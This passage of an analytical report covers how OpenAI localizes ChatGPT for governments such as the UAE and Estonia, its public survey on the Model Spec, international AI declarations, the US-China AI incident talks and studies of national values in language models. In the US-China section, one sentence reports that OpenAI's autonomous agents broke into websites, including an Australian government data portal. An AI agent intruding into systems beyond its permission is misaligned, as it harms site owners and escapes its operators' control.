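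OpenAI would also be judging one of its own backers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti noted that Emirati money could be crucial again as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought another $50 billion.

### What OpenAI has released

OpenAI does not appear to have released the Emirati version that Albergotti described. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with the company, covering government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reported that only one government pilot was running. The pilot converts food-import rules into a form AI systems can read, so that officials can check applications against the rules. Officials make the final decisions, and each assessment links to the regulation behind it.

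OpenAI also lets eligible customers in the UAE process their requests entirely on chips inside the country, an option that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan says is otherwise available only in the United States and Europe. This gives public bodies more legal control over their data but doesn't change the model's answers.

#### Estonia

Of the localized versions, Estonia's is the one people use. AI Leap, a foundation funded by the education ministry and private companies, signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 to develop a learning app called ITI. 10th and 11th grade students began receiving it in January 2026, and the programme has since expanded to all high school grades and to vocational schools. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, a group that includes many of these students.

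ITI looks like ChatGPT but tries to make students work out the answer themselves. When a journalist asked it for the pseudonyms of the Estonian writer Eduard Vilde, it asked why they wanted to know. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, acknowledged in ERR News' *AI Leap project lead* that students saw potential in the app but found it "really annoying", and said his team would make it ask fewer questions. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports that Google made a similar "Socratic" version of Gemini for Estonia.

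About 3,200 students use ITI each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. Many told reporters they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it answers faster. A Korean summary of OpenAI's November 2026 education report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), reports a satisfaction score for ITI of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. OpenAI acknowledges that use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying the effects on learning. AI Leap has published a risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics that covers teaching, data use and the role of technology partners.

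Estonia asked for its own curriculum, its own teaching method and referrals to local counselling services. The Model Spec does not prohibit any of these requests, so the pilot has not tested what happens when a government's values conflict with OpenAI's.

The agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027, and AI Leap is looking for a new supplier to continue ITI until August 2028, in a tender worth up to €2 million. The supplier must provide accounts for at least 20,000 students and 10,000 teachers and may not train models on their data. Treating the underlying model as replaceable gives Estonia leverage that the Model Spec doesn't, because the foundation could move the app to another supplier if the current one's values became a problem.

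#### Other countries

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced Education for Countries, starting with Estonia, Greece, Italy's conference of university rectors, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the UAE and Jordan. Singapore joined in May. In its May update, OpenAI (2026) reported on take-up, saying that 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training and over a million students in Jordan had used an AI assistant called Siraj. OpenAI described lessons, staff training and tools for teachers, but did not mention changing the model's treatment of religion or politics for any country.

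### The public survey

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec itself. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. In 2025 the company also tried asking outsiders for input.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

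People agreed with that model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. This probably overstates public support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences and may have favoured answers that people like, regardless of what the spec required. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

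OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, partly with the help of another model, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

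The rejection is defensible, since someone who ranks four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about a million personalized messages. But the survey gave the public very little power. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the rules that no country can opt out of. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

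*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same project, shows the disagreements more clearly. It includes the criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both requests. A condensed version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't contradict each other. Its criteria for this prompt are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the Islamic context.

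Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They also used the full dataset to score a model's answers. An answer earns credit for each criterion it meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,\bar r_i\,n_i^{1/4}}{S_{\max}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating from −10 to 10, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated the criterion, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. Because of the fourth root, sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. A participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 has as much influence as sixteen people who give another criterion an average of 5. The full dataset thus gives considerable weight to criteria that only one person rated, while the condensed version mostly drops them. When shown new answers, people preferred the one with the higher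 score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Other companies and the arguments over localization

Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have censored content for years in order to operate in some countries. Restricting a chatbot is harder, because its answers are less predictable and users can sometimes coax it past its limits. When the Indian government complained about Gemini, Google avoided part of this problem by restricting answers about the election. Anthropic instead resisted its own government, giving up Pentagon business to keep two limits on military use. One of them, on the mass surveillance of Americans, resembles an OpenAI red line, though OpenAI's is not limited to Americans.

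OpenAI justifies localization by saying that few countries can develop the most capable models and that governments tell it they want to build sovereign AI with the company. The notices in ordinary ChatGPT would also let users know to look elsewhere, an improvement on Chinese models, which often redirect political questions without telling the user that anything is missing.

OpenAI defends the freedom it gives customers by arguing that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them in an open market. Many Estonian students do go back to ordinary ChatGPT, as this argument predicts. But an official whose ministry supplies only one chatbot, or a citizen who needs a permit from a government website, doesn't have that choice.

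Albergotti doubts that governments will control AI as well as they controlled social media, because dissidents can run small open models on their own phones. That may help determined dissidents, but everyone else will mostly use whatever their school or employer provides. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* warns that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is wrong, but any one reader would find it hard to notice a slight tilt repeated across thousands of answers. The tilt would be most likely to go unnoticed in a government's own version, where OpenAI encourages notices but does not require them.

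OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents objectivity as the right default for a product that people use across cultures. But a government that regards a moral question as settled by religious law, as sponsors of the Gulf states' own models may, would see an even-handed answer as taking a side. OpenAI lets such a government override the default in the government's own services. To change ordinary ChatGPT, the government would have to rely on a law that restricts the content, and users would then see a notice in each affected answer giving that law as the reason.

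## What governments signed when offered one text on AI

Besides negotiating with companies such as OpenAI, governments have written joint texts on AI through the United Nations and at a series of summits, and almost every state has accepted at least one. These texts describe the duties of states and developers, but none settles what a chatbot should answer about marriage or a disputed border. A signature is therefore only indirect evidence of how a government would receive a single specification. The record does show which wording governments accept together and what makes them refuse.

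### Five common texts

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first worldwide text on AI ethics in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. That month the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which led to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Paris and New Delhi texts came from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

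| Text | Who accepted it | Who refused, and why | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 members | No member; the United States had left UNESCO | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Switzerland, the United States under President Biden, and others | China and Russia took no part in the negotiations | Yes, for states that ratify it |
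| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | The General Assembly, without a vote | Russia distanced itself after failing to add a clause against interference in domestic affairs; the United States later opposed the panel | No |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | The United States objected to excessive regulation; Britain found too little clarity and too little on national security | No |
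| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | About 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain | None of the leading AI powers | No |

The second table compares what the texts contain on sovereignty and where their wording is weak.

| Text | Sovereignty and national values | Weakened or left out |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | States may regulate data generated in or passing through their territory | A rule against social scoring and mass surveillance is only advice |
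| Council of Europe | Each state applies the duties through its own legal system | National defence is outside the treaty, national security is exempt, and states choose how to cover companies |
| Global Digital Compact | AI should foster diverse cultures and languages | A proposed global fund became a request for voluntary financing options |
| Paris | Mentions linguistic diversity | Little on the catastrophic risks that the Bletchley summit had named |
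| New Delhi | Respect for national sovereignty | No concrete commitments |

The Council of Europe convention shows most clearly how governments weaken a text that will bind them. American negotiators wanted it to cover only public bodies, while the EU, which was finishing its own AI Act, wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise, a state can apply the treaty's principles to companies or deal with them in another way that serves the treaty's aims. The negotiating governments needed these exemptions even though all of them had professed a commitment to human rights and democracy. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council members.

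In September 2024, minutes before the UN General Assembly adopted the Compact and the wider pact it belongs to, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. The vote is weak evidence of how much those 143 governments value sovereignty. They were protecting a text they had spent months negotiating, many of them defend non-interference in other settings, and the UN Charter already contains the principle.

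The Assembly's resolution of August 2025 limits the Compact's panel to non-military AI and to findings that inform policy without prescribing it. The Trump administration opposed the panel anyway. Kratsios, by then the White House technology adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

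### Refusing Paris, signing New Delhi

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. Some observers suspected that Britain had refused simply to stay close to the new American administration, which the British government denied.

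Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. ThePrint (2026) lists them among the signatories along with China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that every G7 member had signed. The reported total rose over time, presumably because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organizations, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later gave a total of 91 endorsements.

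The likely reason the United States signed in New Delhi but not in Paris is that the Paris text made coordination of international governance a priority, whereas the New Delhi text concentrates on access, economic growth and voluntary projects, such as pooling research capabilities. Legal force can't explain the change, since neither text is binding. The word "inclusive" in the title of the Paris statement might have put off an administration hostile to diversity programmes, but it can't explain the change either, because the New Delhi principles are also "inclusive", according to Fortune (2026). MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) took the American signature as a sign of a worldwide shift toward voluntary safety measures.

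At the summit, a day before the declaration came out, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could sign without contradicting him because the text gave nobody any power over American companies. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. If a lack of practical clarity was the obstacle there, a declaration without concrete commitments should have been no easier to accept.

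Fortune also reported that organizers had expected to release the declaration on Friday but released it late on Saturday. The delay suggests the drafters were still bargaining, though it doesn't show which clauses were in dispute.

### Texts that put sovereignty first

China has offered its own common texts since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It applies to AI the position he had set out in Wuzhen. Under the initiative, countries that supply AI to others should respect the buyers' sovereignty and obey their laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system. Every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system.

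If applied consistently, this principle would constrain Chinese exporters as well as American ones. A Chinese model offered in Hanoi, for example, would have to follow Vietnamese law on the South China Sea. The initiative has no complaints procedure, so Vietnam would have to raise any violation with Beijing directly.

Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia, India and Iran, have since adopted similar language. Their text calls for coordinating governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", as translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Members contribute to each other's AI projects voluntarily.

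#### The Bangkok Declaration

The Bangkok Declaration, which the AI for Developing Countries Forum adopted in February 2026, comes closest to making a claim about how models should behave. According to Fulcrum, it holds that a nation should own the creation of models, because whoever chooses the training data and method determines what its citizens read. This reasoning leads to many national models, which would be hard to reconcile with a single specification for all of them.

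The delegates from over 100 countries who adopted the declaration did not necessarily commit their governments to it, let alone commit any money. It is therefore good evidence that the demand for national values is widespread among developing countries, but not that their governments would pay to satisfy it.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China's other proposal. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran,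 Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

The agreement creates an organization based in Shanghai, apparently with few duties concerning AI itself. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an official Chinese account, gives the organization's aims as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoting cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter. Almost any government could support those aims, yet The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reports that no G7 or EU country had joined by October. Membership therefore depends more on the host than on the wording.

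The Business Times argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. The most obvious way would be through access to technology. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi offered to help developing nations build AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to models and computing power and criticized technological restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also proposed an AI ethics department, which some members welcomed. If WAICO creates one, its members will have to work out whether Brazil, Iran and Vietnam can agree on more than access to technology.

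A government can sign both a sovereignty text and a general one. China, Russia and Brazil endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined WAICO in the same year. They could do both because the New Delhi text includes respect for national sovereignty and neither document requires a country to change how its chatbots answer.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI incidents

The United States and China reject each other's ideas about world governance but have been discussing a few specific dangers. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). Officials held the first round in September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

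The immediate subject was what to do when an AI system causes trouble across a border. OpenAI had admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government under attack would not know whether the other had ordered the intrusion. A direct line would let the other government quickly explain that it had not, although it could say the same if it had.

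Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their September summit in Washington, and met again in Shenzhen in November. Each government gave its own account of the results.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | An incident channel and a "China-US AI Dialogue" |
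| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved; "joint guardrails" to follow | Prevent security risks, keep AI under human control, and cooperate more on AI |

The accounts of September differ only in wording, but the public statements did not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel and also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

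The differences over November matter more. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, and asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

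An earlier agreement was much clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement was also voluntary and had no way to check compliance, but it covered a single decision, and anyone can understand what would violate it.

In his November statements, Trump distinguished bilateral talks from global rules. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without saying what they would contain or when they would apply. Trump had also told the UN in 2025 that he wanted an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. He seems willing to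 accept a deal with one rival on a specific danger, but not a UN body.

The talks have also continued despite considerable hostility. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him room to approve such talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. So far, a narrow subject has made it easier for the two rivals to start talking but has not produced a written rule.

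### Weak wording and wide agreement

The AI summits are a fairly good test of whether more precise texts get fewer signatures. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognized that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, ministers in Seoul endorsed a statement that also committed them to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. It had given up nothing by acknowledging a danger, but a threshold might one day apply to a Chinese model. The wording may not have been the only reason, since China's relations with Washington were also poor that spring.

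Making a text vague and voluntary doesn't guarantee signatures either. The Paris statement was both, and two of the countries with the most advanced AI research refused it. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, accepted its non-binding principles. Neither the United States nor China did. Changes of government also matter. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe convention under Biden but refused the Paris statement three weeks into Trump's second term.

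Every UNESCO member, including China and Russia, accepted a quite specific rule that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But UNESCO can't penalize a government that ignores the rule, and members only report on their own progress. Governments seem willing to accept precise wording when breaking it has no consequences, so the lack of legal force probably brings in more signatures than vagueness does.

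The record also understates how much governments disagree. Before offering a text for signature, drafters remove clauses that governments would refuse to accept. They cut the Compact's fund and the European treaty's stricter rules for companies for this reason.

The best counterexample, the Chemical Weapons Convention, comes from outside AI. It bans chemical weapons, obliges states to destroy their stocks and lets inspectors visit chemical plants, and 193 states have joined it. Governments negotiated it for more than a decade, and before they finished, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their own stocks. A bilateral deal on a narrow danger can thus prepare the way for a binding worldwide one. But the negotiators could define a chemical weapon and count the stockpiles, while the United States and China have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.

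## Whether national models hold national values

The delegates in Bangkok and the co-leader of Switzerland's Apertus argued that whoever trains a model shapes its answers. If they are right, Korean and Chinese models should give recognizably Korean and Chinese answers. Researchers have tested this by comparing models with one another and with people in the models' home countries. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measure different things.

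### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

A model can have detailed knowledge of a society without sharing its values. Many Thais regard the head as sacred, so a chatbot that warns a visitor not to touch anyone's head shows knowledge of Thai culture. Whether it would advise a young Thai woman to take a job her parents oppose depends on the chatbot's values.

| Method | What researchers ask | How they score it | Main weakness |
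|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Facts about history, customs or law | Share of correct answers | Shows knowledge only |
| Value surveys | Questions written for people, for example about religion or authority | Distance from a country's average answers | A model has no family, job or faith to report on |
| Concrete dilemmas | What to do in a situation with several acceptable choices | Share of choices that favour one value | Results depend on the situations chosen |

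Survey questions and dilemmas, unlike exam questions, have no correct answers, so a model's score on them means little until researchers know how people in the country would respond.

### Exam questions

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in six languages, with 100 to 227 questions per language. Most came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the great holidays of the Joseon dynasty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

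| Model | Developer's country | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X | South Korea | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| Typhoon | Thailand | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic Llama 3 | Sweden | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

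GPT-4o beat Naver's HyperCLOVA X by 16 points on the Korean questions and Typhoon by 27 on the Thai ones. Qwen2-72B led on the Chinese questions, but only by 3.7 points, or four to eight questions. The Chinese questions also came from C-Eval, a benchmark that Alibaba's developers use to promote their models.

GPT-4o is probably much larger than Typhoon, so a fairer comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the base for both Typhoon and the Nordic model. Both scored about a point lower than Llama on the questions most specific to their own country or region. Korea's HyperCLOVA X did better, beating every foreign model except GPT-4o by at least 14 points on the Korean questions.

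Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate answers about customs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o scored 4.8 for fit with Korean culture, and HyperCLOVA X scored 4.3. HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4o by 4.7 to 4.3 at continuing a passage from a Korean novel. Each language had only two or three raters, so one person's opinion could account for most of that difference. Typhoon and the Nordic model were also less safe than the Llama model they came from.

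All these models date from about 2024. Newer tests also show American models leading on local knowledge, as Google's Gemma did against India's Sarvam. But American models differ from one another. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compares what people in nine countries consider important about their culture with what models emphasize when they describe it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people less well the further a country's culture was from that of the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed fairly evenly across the countries and led in six of them, which suggests that a foreign developer can narrow the gap.

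Exams can also test the wrong knowledge. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes tests that focus on historical events and high culture, which often belong to world culture, or on outsiders' clichés about a people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) replaces the official answer key with the consensus among local respondents. It scores ten models on how closely they match that consensus on subjects such as religion, ethics and economic values, so it comes closer to measuring values.

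### Value surveys

Most tests of a model's values borrow from one of two research programmes. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on dimensions of culture, which now number six: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. Researchers ask a model similar questions and calculate which country's average is closest to its answers.

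Early studies, including those by Durmus and colleagues (2023) and Tao and colleagues (2024), found that models answered much like people in the United States or other Western countries, according to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026). Durmus and colleagues drew their questions from international opinion surveys. Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. All five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). In a later study, however, GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

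#### DeepSeek closest to the United States

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, 50 times each, and compared the results with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Each dimension depends on the average answers to four questions. The formula for acceptance of unequal power is

$$\mathrm{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

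where $m_{07}$ is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and $C$ is a constant that puts the midpoint at 50. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the gaps between its scores $s_d$ and the country's scores $h_d$:

$$D = \sum_{d=1}^{6} |s_d - h_d|$$

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest, at a distance of 52, or less than nine points per dimension. Both DeepSeek models were furthest from China, differing by more than 40 points per dimension on average. Two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran, and the French model Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as people in France would, all eight were closer to the United States than to France. They concluded that a model reflects its training data rather than its developer's country.

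#### Chinese models with Chinese values

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo and had four models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5) label which of Hofstede's dimensions each one concerned and what agreeing with it implied. Agreeing that "Unpaid internships should be banned", for instance, counted as rejecting unequal power.

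Negru and colleagues then prompted the same four models to agree or disagree with each statement. The American models generally supported the ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese ones tended to oppose it. On all six dimensions, the two groups differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do in Hofstede's data. Switching between English and Chinese mostly made no statistically significant difference, so the researchers concluded that models keep the values of the country where they were developed, whatever language the user writes in.

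#### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree about DeepSeek more than their conclusions suggest. When Negru and colleagues scored each model separately on all the statements, DeepSeek rejected unequal power about as firmly as the American models and was the most indulgent of the four. Both results are contrary to the Chinese survey results. The evidence that Chinese models hold Chinese values therefore comes largely from Qwen, which Luther and Brown did not test. Negru and colleagues suggest that the two models may capture different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind.

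The comparison between groups also left out every statement on which the American and Chinese groups agreed. This guarantees a gap between them but not its direction, so the match with human data on all six dimensions is still evidence of a national difference. But the difference may be smaller than this comparison suggests. Across all statements on unequal power, scored from −2 to 2, GPT-4.1 (−0.10 in English) was much closer to the Chinese model Qwen (−0.04 in Chinese) than to the other American model, Llama (−0.52 in English). The labels are uncertain too, because the models that took the test also wrote the scoring key. Human checkers mostly confirmed the key, but none of them appears to have been Chinese, and nobody who spoke Chinese checked the translations.

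Luther and Brown's method has different weaknesses. Hofstede wrote many of his questions for people with jobs and bosses, and the researchers had to reword them slightly so that every model would answer. The formula also magnifies small changes. If the average answer to question 7 shifts by half a point, the score for unequal power moves by 17.5 points, about twice DeepSeek V3.1's average gap from the United States. Luther and Brown found that one or two questions accounted for most of the variation in each dimension. A model that gave middling answers to everything would score near 50 throughout and resemble whichever country had the most average scores, which may explain why two American models were closest to Iran.

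DeepSeek often refuses questions about Chinese politics, but it answers questions about bosses, leisure and risk, which China's regulators do not test, more like an American than a Chinese respondent. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that a government can shape a model's whole outlook through political rules.

### Refusals by language

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues studied which political figures models decline to discuss. They asked 14 American, European, Israeli, Chinese and Russian models for information about 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers, and analysed 156,486 answers. Each model answered in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported.

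Only 3.3 percent of the answers were refusals, but several models refused more often about people from their own country. GigaChat, from the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the Russian technology company Yandex, refused very often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, which agrees with the experiments on Chinese political requests.

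This pattern is not limited to authoritarian countries. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Chinese models also do not all refuse in the same way. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it was among the models most likely to leave out facts that most others mentioned. The omission measure is less reliable than the refusal count because it counts a fact as missing only if 80 percent of the models mention it. Most of the models were Western, and only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any fact that met this threshold.

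These refusals are better evidence of the companies' policies than of the models' values. GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave identical replies to different questions, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer. Noels and colleagues also warn that they cannot establish intent, since a model may refuse because it knows nothing about the person. Ignorance is a weak explanation when a Russian model refuses most often for questions asked in Russian about Russians, though it could explain some of the other refusals.

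### Whether the scores are stable

Comparing countries' models would be pointless if a model's apparent values changed with every rewording of a question. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test developed largely at Russian universities, measured how much rewording changes those values. It covered 20 models, including GigaChat, YandexGPT and several other Russian ones, and used 224 short dilemmas with two acceptable choices. One choice favoured religion, tradition or obedience, and the other favoured secular values or personal freedom. The score is the share of choices of the second kind, from 0 to 1.

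Scores depended heavily on the role the model played. They averaged 0.57 when a model acted on someone's behalf and 0.80 when it judged another person's behaviour. On dilemmas about obedience and freedom, GigaChat 2 Max's score varied by 0.46 between roles, almost half the scale. A claim that a model is "60 percent secular" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the mix of situations tested.

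Rankings of the models held up better. Didenko and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $W$, which depends on the number of conditions $m$ and the average rank correlation between them, $\bar\rho$:

$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\bar\rho}{m}$$

Kendall's $W$ is 1 when all $m$ rankings are identical and averages $1/m$ when they are random. Between the English and Russian versions of the dilemmas, $W$ was 0.91, against 0.5 expected by chance. Across the four roles, on questions of religion and tradition, the mean rank correlation $\bar\rho$ was only 0.35, so $W$ was 0.51, against 0.25 expected by chance. Models at the top and bottom of the rankings changed little, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first or second in every role. In the middle, the Russian model T-Lite ranged from 19th to 4th place on questions of obedience, depending on its role.

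The models' choices did not divide by nationality. Averaged over the four roles, the Russian models chose the option listed second, which was usually the secular or freer one, between 58 and 73 percent of the time. The American models ranged from 55 percent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the options always appeared in the same order, a habit of picking the second one would look like a secular outlook. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the dilemmas, and no people answered them, so the test cannot show whether YandexGPT answers as Russians would.

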